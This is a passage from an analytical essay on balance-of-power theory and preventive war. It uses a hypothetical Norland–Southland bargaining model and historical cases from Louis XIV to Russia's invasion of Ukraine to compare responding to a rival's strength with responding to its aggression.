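The European record may also be unusual. Levy and Thompson thought its arrangements probably did not generalise. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight other cases, from the Assyrian empire to East Asia before 1900. States in these systems sometimes balanced, but this did not reliably stop one state from taking over, and lasting hegemonies were common.

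Two of the cases in Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* bear directly on the choice of trigger. In one, the ancient Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another, finishing in 221 BC. Qin was both the strongest state and the most aggressive, and its rivals knew it. They formed several coalitions, the last in 241 BC, but Qin broke these up with bribes, threats and offers of separate peace, while the rivals went on fighting each other. Either trigger would have required them to act decades earlier, but they lacked a way to keep acting together.

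The other case is the rise of Rome in the Greek world. In about 201 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was attacking cities around the Aegean. Rome had just defeated Carthage and was stronger than Macedon. It beat Philip, and within about sixty years it ruled Greece. Rhodes and Pergamum had responded to a nearby aggressor, much as Walt would expect, but their appeal helped bring in a more distant state that proved more dangerous. A conduct trigger carries this risk because it does not depend on the strength of the states that come to help.

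Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that they gave strong grounds for rejecting the view that international politics naturally tends toward balance. He separated the claim that states try to balance from the claim that a balance results. In a blog post on the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he wrote that only a weak version of the theory might survive, one that gives up Waltz's link between the two claims. The second claim matters more for a policy of opposing the strongest state, but it has less support than the first.

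### The coalitions against Louis XIV

France had the largest army in western Europe for most of Louis XIV's personal reign, which began in 1661. Other governments formed several coalitions against it, but these fell apart. If those governments had been responding to strength alone, they should have formed a coalition early and maintained it.

In 1667 Louis XIV invaded the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium. The Dutch Republic was then his ally and was at war with England. The Dutch made peace with England that summer, and in January 1668 the two joined Sweden in a Triple Alliance to press Louis into a settlement. French strength had been obvious before the invasion, so it does not explain the timing of the alliance. It helps explain why the Dutch took the invasion so seriously, since a French conquest would have put a strong army on their border.

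Louis then dismantled the alliance. He promised Charles II of England money in a secret treaty of 1670, won over Sweden with subsidies, and persuaded the emperor Leopold, who ruled Austria, to promise neutrality. In 1672 he invaded the Dutch Republic with English help. France was no weaker than in 1668, but two of the three allies had changed sides. French armies overran much of the republic and moved into German territory, and in 1673 Leopold and Spain joined the Dutch. England left the war the following year, largely because Parliament would not pay for it.

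Neither theory fits the next decade well. Louis occupied Strasbourg in peacetime in 1681 and took Luxembourg in 1684, so France was strong, close and aggressive. Yet Leopold accepted a truce that left both places in French hands, because an Ottoman army had besieged Vienna in 1683 and he could not easily fight on two fronts. Frendem (2016) builds a general theory on this problem in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*. A state has to fear its neighbours as well as a potential hegemon, and it cannot use the same troops against both. Neighbours may also ally with the hegemon. On this view, a government may have sound reasons to tolerate a state that it clearly sees is dangerous.

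Leopold had more freedom once his armies began to win in Hungary. He joined Spain, Sweden and several German princes in the defensive League of Augsburg in 1686. When Louis attacked across the Rhine in 1688, a much larger coalition formed, and England joined after the Dutch leader William of Orange took the English throne.

The war over the Spanish succession comes closest to a response to capability alone, because Louis's grandson had inherited Spain lawfully. But William could not at first persuade the English or the Dutch to fight over the inheritance, and both recognised the new king in early 1701. Opinion in both countries turned against Louis as he preserved his grandson's right to the French throne, put troops into fortresses that the Dutch had garrisoned in the Spanish Netherlands, and secured trading privileges in Spanish America for French merchants. In September the English and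 Dutch signed an alliance with Leopold. Vattel thought the allies too suspicious, but the English and Dutch had waited to see how Louis would use his advantage. Leopold had not, but he also wanted the Spanish throne for his own son.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

Britain and France made peace in 1802. Over the next year, Napoleon annexed Piedmont, intervened in Switzerland and kept troops in the Dutch republic. Britain, which had broken its own promise to hand over Malta, declared war in May 1803. Russia turned against France after Napoleon's men seized the Duke of Enghien, a French prince, on neutral territory in 1804 and shot him. Austria joined the coalition in 1805, after Napoleon had made himself king of Italy and annexed Genoa. All three governments had known for years how strong France was, and each broke with it shortly after a particular French act.

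Prussia had the same information and stayed neutral. It even accepted Hanover, a German possession of the British king, from Napoleon. It went to war in October 1806, after learning that Napoleon had offered to give Hanover back to Britain. He destroyed its main armies within weeks, before Russian help could arrive. Prussia's decision to fight had little to do with the European balance of power, although by then its leaders were also worried about French influence over the rest of Germany.

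Between 1807 and 1812 Napoleon was at the height of his power, and most of the continent was on his side. Russia allied with him in 1807. Austria fought him again in 1809, lost, and gave him an archduchess in marriage the next year. Austria and Prussia supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812. Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden first fought him together in 1813, after he had lost most of an army in Russia. Even then, Austria tried to mediate before joining the war in August, when he rejected its terms. The historian Paul Schroeder has used this period, among others, to argue that states facing a great threat often hide from it or join the stronger side.

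A follower of Waltz can reply that defeated governments had no real choice and changed sides as soon as it was safe. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of what governments want, but it is less useful for designing a trigger, because a state that approaches dominance gives others a stronger reason to oppose it and also makes them less able to do so. Between 1807 and 1812, the second effect was larger on most of the continent.

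Aggression by itself has not always been enough to produce a coalition. Austria, Prussia and Russia took all of Poland's territory in stages between 1772 and 1795. This was one of the clearest cases of unprovoked aggression in the period, but no coalition formed to stop them. Poland was weak, the three aggressors were strong and acted together, and no other great power expected to be attacked next. Europe's governments combined against aggressors they also considered strong enough to threaten them. This pattern is closer to Walt's view than to Waltz's, but it does not fit a pure conduct trigger, which would apply to aggressors regardless of their strength.

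### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States far ahead of every other state. *America Unrivaled* (Ikenberry 2002) put the American share of world military research and development at roughly 80 per cent. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that the country predominated in economics, money, technology and culture. Yet no group of major powers formed a military alliance to contain it. NATO, which might have dissolved without a Soviet enemy, grew from 16 members to 32 by 2024.

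Waltz thought that a new balance would form eventually, but that his theory could not predict when. The prediction may prove right, but it is difficult to test without a date. Other writers have offered four explanations for the delay.

Geography is one possible explanation for why states have not combined against the United States. Oceans separate it from the other great powers, and Levy and Thompson regard it as the successor to the Dutch and British sea powers, which continental states seldom opposed. This explanation fits Europe and much of Asia, but not Canada and Mexico, which border the United States by land and have not sought allies against it.

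The size of the American lead can explain why Canada and Mexico have not balanced against the United States. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the gap was too wide for any plausible coalition to close, so balancing would have taken great effort and failed. But futility explains only why states would put up with American power, not why Poland and the Baltic states worked so hard to join an alliance led by the United States.

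American restraint better explains why no coalition formed against the United States. Walt and Ikenberry both argue that the United States did not seem to threaten the independence of other major powers, and Ikenberry adds that it had bound itself to its allies through institutions in which they had a say. The 2003 invasion of Iraq partly tests this explanation. The United States attacked a sovereign state over the objections of France, Germany and Russia, but no military coalition formed in response. Either its general restraint mattered less than Ikenberry supposed, or the French and German governments sensibly judged that their countries were not potential targets.

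The last explanation is free-riding, with each state hoping that another will contain the strongest power. This is plausible for states that wanted the United States contained, but most American allies showed no such wish. They free-rode on American protection instead. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, argues that American primacy discourages allies from paying for their own defence and has united the adversaries of the United States. China and Russia have expanded their forces and drawn closer together, which is the best evidence that some balancing occurred. However, both have American forces or American allies near their borders, so Walt's theory can explain their behaviour as easily as Waltz's.

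Geography and restraint together explain most of the pattern, and the size of the American lead explains why some states that disliked American power did little about it. Because all three conditions held at once, the period cannot show what would happen to an equally powerful state that lacked one of them, such as a land power with many strong neighbours.

### Soft balancing

Some scholars thought that researchers had overlooked non-military opposition to the strongest state. In 2005 Robert Pape and T. V. Paul separately described "soft balancing", in which states use diplomacy, institutions and economic measures to delay or frustrate a stronger state without challenging it militarily. Their main evidence came from the Iraq war. France, Germany and Russia worked to deny the United States a Security Council resolution authorising the invasion, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American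 ground troops attack from Turkish territory. Pape believed that such measures could make American policy harder to carry out and might lead to military balancing later.

Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same issue of *International Security*. They pointed out that states obstruct one another all the time for reasons unrelated to the balance of power. Most Turks opposed the war, and Turkish leaders worried about its effect on the Kurds. Russia sold weapons to China partly because its arms industry needed customers. An action counts as balancing only if it is meant to check American power, and Brooks and Wohlforth found little sign of this motive. Thomas Mowle and David Sacko went further and called soft balancing "balancing that does not balance at all".

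The critics are right about motive, and their point also helps to classify the Iraq case. American power had been overwhelming throughout the 1990s, but the most visible obstruction came when the United States prepared to invade Iraq. If soft balancing is the correct name for it, the trigger was mostly conduct. The responses were also among the mildest available, which carry little risk for the states that use them. They did not stop the invasion, but Turkey forced a change in the American plan by closing the northern route.

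### A standing rule against the strongest

Suppose Norland and its neighbours all agree to a rule that members must oppose whichever state grows strongest. Some state is always the strongest, so the rule would always apply, and members would have to oppose that state even if it was friendly. Europe's great powers did not behave this way. A rule closer to their practice would apply only when a state's land forces came close to dominating all the others combined. But by then, as in 1807, the state may be able to defeat or intimidate the members one at a time.

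The members would also disagree about which states the rule covered. In the eighteenth century, France usually had the stronger army and Britain the stronger navy, and each could have cited the rule against the other.

Even with an agreed measure, members would be tempted to shirk. Suppose Norland has five neighbours, each of which would lose 100 units if Norland came to dominate the region. A neighbour that joins the coalition gives up 20 units and lowers the chance of domination by 10 percentage points. It gains only 0.1 × 100 = 10 units from this, so it does better to stay out, even though its contribution is worth 50 units to the five together. If all five join, each gains 50 units and gives up 20, leaving 30. A neighbour that stays out while the other four join gains 40 and gives up nothing. If every neighbour reasons this way, none joins. The economist Mancur Olson showed that this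 problem affects many kinds of groups.

States may still be reluctant to join a coalition when the trigger is conduct, as members of the League of Nations found, but an invasion gives some of them stronger reasons to act. The victim has to fight anyway, and the states next to it may now expect a much larger loss if they stay out. A strong state's growth poses a smaller and less certain danger, spread across all states, and gives a reluctant government an easy excuse for staying out, since the strong state has done nothing yet.

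Norland can make the shirking worse with private offers, as Louis did with England and Napoleon did with Prussia. Accepting one is risky because Norland cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger, which is known as the commitment problem. A government may still accept because the reward comes at once, while the danger may fall on a later government.

The coalition that finally defeated Napoleon dealt with these incentives directly. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each undertook to keep 150,000 men in the field, a commitment the others could check. They also agreed not to make the kind of separate peace that had broken earlier coalitions. Britain, the richest of them, promised the other three £5 million in subsidies for that year's campaign. The four powers agreed to these terms only after two decades of war, when their armies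 were already in France.

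## Why can a shift in power lead to war when no state has misbehaved?

The commitment problem that made it risky to accept private offers from Louis XIV or Napoleon can also cause a war by itself. If Norland is growing and a neighbour cannot rely on its promises, the neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even though Norland has broken no rule.

### Why a bargain can fail

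War destroys lives and wealth, so some division of the disputed goods would almost always leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation of war between calculating governments has to show why they cannot agree on such a division. A rival's growth is not enough to explain this, because the rising state wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak and so has a strong reason to offer concessions now and promise more later.

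Fearon found two convincing obstacles to a peaceful deal. First, governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have reasons to bluff. Second, they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to war. This second obstacle remains even if each government understands the other's aims perfectly. In the usual account of the security dilemma, by contrast, governments arm because they are unsure of one another's intentions.

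In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but a state that controlled much of the Gulf's oil could have charged Americans more for it, whatever its leaders intended. The example is an imperfect fit because Iraq had already misbehaved by invading Kuwait.

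### A worked example

Suppose Norland and one neighbour, Southland, share the tolls from a strait, worth 1 a year. Both value each year's tolls at 90 per cent of the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A war has a one-off cost of 1 for Southland, and the winner keeps all the tolls for good. Southland would win with probability 0.6 if it fought this year and with probability *q* if it fought in any later year. Each year Norland proposes a division, and Southland accepts it or fights.

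War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to Southland. War next year would be worth 10*q* − 1. Once Norland is stronger, it has to offer Southland just that much to prevent a war and has no reason to offer more. This year it can give Southland at most the whole year's tolls. The best peace that Southland can expect is therefore worth

1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1).

If *q* is 0.55, this comes to 5.05, and Southland keeps the peace. If *q* is 0.3, it comes to 2.8, and Southland fights. The break-even value of *q* is about 0.544, so an expected fall of less than six percentage points is enough to start a war.

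Both sides would do better under a lasting treaty than in a war. Assume that the war also costs Norland 1. At *q* = 0.3, fighting now gives Southland 5 and Norland 3. A treaty that permanently gave Southland 55 per cent and Norland 45 per cent would leave them with 5.5 and 4.5. Norland would gladly sign it today. But next year Norland could cut Southland's share to 20 per cent, and Southland would gain nothing by fighting, because a war would then be worth only 2 to it.

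The example assumes that Norland dictates the terms, which may be too harsh an assumption. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) instead considered the most a rising state could credibly promise. Norland will never settle for less than it could win by fighting, but it could leave the rest to Southland. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Southland's chance of winning next year | War now | Best peace if Norland dictates terms | Best peace Norland could credibly promise |
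|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | 6.85 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 3.70 | 5.50 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.80 | 4.60 |

When *q* is 0.4, war depends on how hard a bargain Norland drives, but when *q* is 0.3, no promise that Norland would have reason to keep can prevent it. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. The surplus here is 2. At *q* = 0.3, the value of war to Norland rises from 3 this year to 6 next year. Next year's 6 is worth 5.4 today, so the shift is 2.4, which exceeds the surplus. At *q* = 0.4, the shift is only 1.5, which is less than the surplus.

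Powell showed that the same condition applies to two other causes of war. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that continues to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Giving up strategic territory can have a similar effect. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and Fearon reports that a main reason was its fear that he would use them to press for more.

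### What each assumption does

Patience makes preventive war more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.5, war now would be worth only 0.2 to Southland, less than the 1 it could receive this year alone, so it would not fight whatever happened to *q*. With a factor of 0.99, it would fight if its chance of winning would otherwise fall below about 0.596. Real leaders are probably less patient than that. Levy notes that they suffer the political consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. But he also cites evidence that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and a declining state faces a loss.

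The cost of war has little effect on the break-even if Norland still dictates terms. Doubling Southland's cost to 2 lowers the break-even only from 0.544 to 0.533. A higher cost makes war less attractive this year, but it also weakens Southland's threat to fight next year, so Norland can offer less. Costs have more effect if Southland can bargain for a share of what peace saves.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that war settles the matter for good. Suppose that victory in any year secured the tolls for only five years, after which a recovered Norland took them all. War now would be worth about 1.5 instead of 5, and the break-even would fall from 0.544 to about 0.37, so Southland would accept a much larger decline before fighting. If victory secured only three years of tolls, Southland would prefer peace even at *q* = 0.3. A war that leaves the loser able to rebuild only postpones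 the commitment problem. This is a serious limit on the argument, since few modern wars eliminate the defeated state.

The example also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell considered a government that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins. Such a government may reject a settlement that would benefit the country because peace would strengthen its domestic opponents, who cannot commit to sharing the gains with it later.

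Finally, the model assumes that Southland knows its chances exactly. *Peaceful Uncertainty* adds uncertain and continually revised estimates of power to a model of this type, and finds that commitment problems still cause wars but that earlier models predict too many. A government that suddenly seems to have the upper hand should consider that it may have misread the balance of power, and that its advantage and the decline it expects may both be smaller than they look.

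### Consequences for the two triggers

If Southland adopts a pure conduct trigger and waits until Norland attacks, the value of fighting will have fallen from 5 to 2 in the worst case in the table. Southland may never have grounds to act, because a much stronger Norland can get most of the tolls by asking for them. A conduct trigger can therefore come too late when a shift is large and fast, and one that covers only invasion misses the harm Southland fears most.

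A conduct trigger can still help with smaller shifts. Fearon observed that the declining state has a commitment problem too, because it would have less reason to fight now if it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms. Suppose Norland fully believes that Southland will go to war if its share falls below a stated level. Southland can then hold out for terms close to those in the last column of the table. This prevents war at *q* = 0.4 but not at *q* = 0.3, where Norland would rather fight than accept the terms Southland needs.

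A capability trigger lets Southland act in time, but if the response is war, the trigger causes the war it is meant to avoid. Norland's growth then sets off a war that destroys a fifth of everything the two states had to divide. Kant's objection to announcing such a rule also applies. If Southland instead responds to the same growth by finding an ally, and the alliance keeps its chance of winning next year at 0.55 instead of 0.3, peace becomes worth slightly more than war. The model therefore supports early action against a large shift much better than it supports early attack.

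### Hidden arming and mistaken wars

Norland's growth in the example happens without any decision by its government, as economic growth might. But *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make. If other states could see those investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter governments from making them, and peace would prevail. This is the best theoretical case for a capability trigger backed by force. It applies to a visible programme that a government could stop, but not to general growth, which Norland could end only by making its people poorer.

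When rivals cannot see a government's military investment, the government may be tempted to arm and present the new balance of power as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

The worked example shows how easily the mistake can happen. Suppose that Southland's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 if Norland is running a secret weapons programme and will otherwise stay at 0.6. The best peace is worth 2.8 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. If *a* is the probability that the programme exists, Southland will prefer war when

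5.5 − 2.7*a* < 5,

that is, when *a* is above about 19 per cent. At that threshold, Southland would be attacking an innocent Norland about four times in five, and doing so rationally on its own calculation. A cheaper war makes this worse. If Southland's cost were halved, the threshold would fall to about 17 per cent. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 resembles this case. Iraq no longer had an active nuclear programme, but it had hidden one before 1991 and had later obstructed inspectors, so its denials carried little weight.

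Norland could try to prove its innocence by admitting inspectors. This may not work if the inspections would also reveal how to attack Norland, or if Southland suspects that inspectors would miss a small hidden site.

### American decisions on the Soviet and Chinese bombs

Levy gives three examples to show that declining states do not always choose preventive war. Britain accepted American growth in the late nineteenth century, and the United States twice decided not to attack a hostile government that was approaching its first nuclear test.

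Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had a nuclear monopoly and knew it would not last. Some American officers favoured war with the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, and for a time the British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening one. The Truman administration never came close to ordering an attack. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and in May 1949 a military study concluded that a planned atomic offensive against Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could probably have overrun western Europe. Officials also thought they had more time, because American intelligence had put the most likely date of a first Soviet bomb at 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

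The Truman administration considered preventive war again in NSC-68, its secret strategy review of April 1950. It rejected the idea partly because the attack would probably fail and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. That September, Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

Dwight Eisenhower, his successor, was less sure at first. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, which Powell quotes, he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different cause of war, one that requires no shift in power. A state may fight because staying armed forever would cost more than removing the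 threat. Eisenhower's administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

In July 1963, when Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, President John F. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied options that included sabotage and air strikes, but a State Department analysis in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of such action. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack, but they left open the possibility of striking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for other reasons. China's conduct would then have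 given the United States an occasion to strike, although the motive would have been China's capability. China held its first test on 16 October 1964.

The bargaining model easily explains why the United States did not attack China. The United States had tens of thousands of warheads and China was about to have one, so the American chance of winning a war was not going to fall by much. The Soviet case is harder to explain, because the first Soviet bomb looked like the start of a very large shift in power. But an attack would have been expensive and would not have permanently kept the Soviet Union from having nuclear weapons. The shift was also slower than it first appeared, since the Soviet Union needed several more years to build enough bombs and aircraft to devastate the United States. In the meantime, the United States could enlarge its own arsenal and organise NATO.

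These explanations are plausible, but they are not a strong test, because an analyst who already knows that no war occurred can usually find values for *q* and the cost of war that predict peace. American leaders also gave both moral and military reasons for not attacking, so we cannot tell from the Soviet case whether the moral reasons alone would have stopped them if an attack had looked easy.

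Waiting also carried risks. The Soviet Union and China never attacked the United States with nuclear weapons, and an American attack in 1948 might have started a terrible war to prevent one that never came. But some historians think having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war in 1962. Truman accepted a continuing risk instead of a certain disaster. His decision looks right, though perhaps less obviously than the absence of nuclear war suggests.

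### How often states fight preventive wars, and which states

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy finds preventive reasoning in many decisions for war but knows of no case where it was enough on its own to cause one. The two positions are partly compatible, since fear of decline may have made each war more likely without being enough to cause it.

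The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how the causes combine. Levy reports that Japan feared the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur, all of which fits the model. But Fearon emphasises that Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan knew that its army was better than the Russians supposed, but could not prove this without revealing its plans. With better information, Russia might have offered enough to avoid the war, despite the shift in power.

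The evidence for 1914 is disputed. Levy holds that German leaders wanted war, while Fearon thinks they were willing to risk one but hoped at first that Russia would back down. In Fearon's view, fear of decline made them reckless but did not make war certain. A Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would not have helped much because, Fearon argues, everyone could see that Russia would have no reason to keep it after completing its military expansion.

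In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy proposed that a state's motive for preventive war depends on how fast it expects to decline militarily, how far behind it expects to fall, and how likely it thinks a later war is. He later added that fast shifts leave less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 fits this account. Czechoslovakia had agreed to sell Egypt a large quantity of arms the year before, Israeli leaders thought another war was inevitable, and their early attempts to obtain comparable weapons had failed. In the mid-1930s, by contrast, Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy considers this expectation critical to Britain's choice of appeasement.

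Whether a declining state starts a war may also depend on its type of government. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. According to his study, declining authoritarian leaders preferred preventive war, whereas declining democracies accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending on whether the challenger was also a democracy. His definition of war required at least 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes limited strikes such as Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor.

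Levy calls Schweller's claim too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to fight preventive wars. In the Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003), published three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Silverstone wrote that the coming war would be the first preventive war a democracy had fought. Schweller was mainly concerned with rising challengers that could overtake a leading state, and Iraq was far too weak for that, so the war does not refute everything he argued. But it suggests that democracies' restraint depends partly on how weak the target is.

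Public opinion provides little protection against preventive war either. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports that 76 per cent of Americans surveyed in November 2003 agreed that their country should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. But support for preventive war rose sharply when the questions described specific threats. A democratic government that wanted to act on a capability trigger could therefore probably win public support by describing the danger vividly enough.

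### Making the promise believable

A slower shift gives the rising state time to compensate its neighbour. Suppose Southland's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but by five percentage points a year over six years. Norland can then keep the peace by giving Southland 95 per cent of the tolls in the first year and five points less each year, down to 70 per cent in the sixth, before cutting Southland's share to 20 per cent. Southland receives just enough each year to make waiting worthwhile, even though the total shift is the same as the one that caused a war when it happened all at once. Some proposals to slow the development of advanced AI rely on similar reasoning.

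Slowing a shift may require Norland to give up growth that would have benefited its people. If Southland uses the extra time only to prepare a better attack, Norland will regret having agreed to slow down.

Another remedy is to share control of the source of power. Fearon interprets the old practice of "compensation" as an example. A state that gained territory let its rivals make similar gains, so they had less reason to attack it. Austria, Prussia and Russia did this when they divided Poland, which shows that a bargain can keep the peace among strong states and still ruin a weak one. France and West Germany found a better version after the Second World War. In 1952, they and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which made it harder for a recovering Germany to turn its industry to war without the others noticing.

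The first step toward shared control can create its own commitment problem. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities, and said it would give up its own bombs afterward. The Soviet Union wanted the ban on weapons to come first. Each government was asking the other to give up its advantage in exchange for a promise.

A rising state can also limit its own ability to break a deal. If Norland could commit to leaving Southland 55 per cent of the tolls for good, both would avoid the war. A treaty alone would not bind Norland, but it could make a breach slow and visible, for instance by dismantling the bases it would need for an attack, or accept foreign troops whom it would have to defeat first. When West Germany rearmed in 1955, it renounced the manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on its territory and placed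 its combat forces under NATO command, while American, British and French troops remained in the country. These arrangements reassured France largely because the United States backed them and was much stronger than West Germany. A state that is about to become stronger than every possible guarantor would find it much harder to make the same promise believable.

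## What happened when each trigger was enforced?

The best-known attempts to stop a dangerous capability by force have gone badly, though a state that expects a rival to overtake it may have good reasons to act early. In the three cases below, the target started a secret weapons programme, turned out not to have the weapons, or still had nuclear material that inspectors could not reach. States that responded to aggression had better evidence and usually more partners, but they fully reversed it only in Kuwait, where the aggressor had neither a veto nor a great power willing to protect it.

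| Case | What set off the response | Evidence | Speed | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Invasion | Beyond doubt | Sanctions after 46 days | About 50 League members | Italy conquered Ethiopia |
| Iraq in Kuwait, 1990–91 | Invasion | Beyond doubt | Sanctions after 4 days, war after 168 | More than 30 states sent forces | The coalition expelled Iraq |
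| Russia in Ukraine, 2014 and 2022 | Seizure of Crimea, then full invasion | Russia denied its role in 2014; beyond doubt in 2022 | Sanctions after 18 days in 2014 and at once in 2022 | Mostly Western states | Ukraine survived but lost territory |
| Osirak, 1981 | Reactor close to starting up | Clear on the reactor, disputed on its purpose | Before the reactor ran | Israel | Reactor destroyed, secret programme begun |
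| Iraq, 2003 | Suspected banned weapons | Mostly wrong | Before any known attack plan | Mainly the United States and Britain | Government overthrown, no stockpiles found |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Enriched uranium and missiles, along with past attacks | Strong on uranium, disputed on weapons work | Before Iran had a bomb | Israel and the United States | Sites wrecked, uranium out of inspectors' reach |

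### Italy and Ethiopia

During 1935 Italy shipped a large army to its colonies beside Ethiopia. Ethiopia appealed repeatedly to the League of Nations, but the League could call for sanctions only against a member that went to war in breach of its Covenant. Italy invaded on 3 October. Four days later the other members of the League's Council agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant. Italy had a permanent seat on the Council but could not veto a finding against itself. About fifty states accepted the finding, and on 18 November they stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods.

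League members went on selling Italy oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France wanted Italian help against Germany, and the British navy did not want to lose ships in a war with Italy that it might soon need against Japan. An oil embargo would also have needed cooperation from the United States, which was outside the League and was selling Italy more oil than before. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia, and their governments dropped the plan only after newspapers published it. Italian troops, who had used mustard gas, entered Addis Ababa in May 1936. The League ended the sanctions in July.

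Britain and France weakened their response to Italy's conduct because they feared Germany's growing power, but they lost Italy as a partner anyway. By November 1936 Mussolini was speaking of an "axis" between Rome and Berlin. He reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He may have been exaggerating, but the case is better evidence against half-measures than against waiting for an invasion before acting. Waiting still hurt Ethiopia, because sanctions can take a year to work and it lost the war in seven months.

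### Iraq and Kuwait

Iraq massed troops on Kuwait's border in July 1990, but most governments thought it was bluffing in a dispute over oil and debts. It invaded on 2 August and took the country in about a day. Within hours, the Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, and four days later it imposed an almost complete trade embargo. In November it authorised the use of "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. A coalition began an air war on 17 January and had expelled the Iraqi army by the end of February.

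Conditions for enforcement were unusually good. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier, but it now wanted good relations with Washington and voted for the use of force. China abstained. Iraq's army was next to Saudi Arabia's oil fields, which alarmed many governments, but it was much weaker than the American army. Saudi Arabia provided bases. Foreign governments, mainly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid most of the American costs, so the coalition largely avoided the shirking that had been a problem in earlier ones.

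The same Iraqi government had invaded Iran in September 1980. At the time, the Council called for an end to the fighting but did not demand that Iraq withdraw. Iran was holding American diplomats hostage and had few allies. The two invasions were similar acts, so the difference in response came from who the victim was and what else was at stake.

After the war over Kuwait, the Council turned to Iraq's capabilities. Resolution 687, passed in April 1991, made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq accepted, though as a defeated state it had little choice. Inspectors then found a large nuclear weapons programme that foreign intelligence services had mostly missed.

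### Russia and Ukraine

In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament and airports. Russia denied that they were its troops, and President Vladimir Putin admitted that they were only in April, after annexing the territory. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. In the General Assembly, 100 states voted to treat Crimea's referendum on joining Russia as invalid, but 58 abstained. The United States and the European Union (EU) began with travel bans and asset freezes on named officials. The EU restricted Russian banks and oil technology only at the end of July, after a missile fired from territory held by pro-Russian fighters shot down a Malaysian airliner and killed 298 people.

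The EU bought about a third of its gas from Russia, and its governments would not give that up over Crimea. In 2015, several European energy companies agreed to help Russia build another pipeline under the Baltic Sea. Uncertainty about who was responsible caused some of the delay in 2014, but the economic losses from a stronger response mattered more, because the response stayed mild even after the facts were clear.

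The United States had been publicising Russia's preparations since late 2021, months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments threatened severe sanctions but held them back, even though Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked for them before the attack. They reasoned that a punishment already imposed could no longer deter. The threat did not prevent the invasion, though nobody can know whether earlier sanctions would have worked better.

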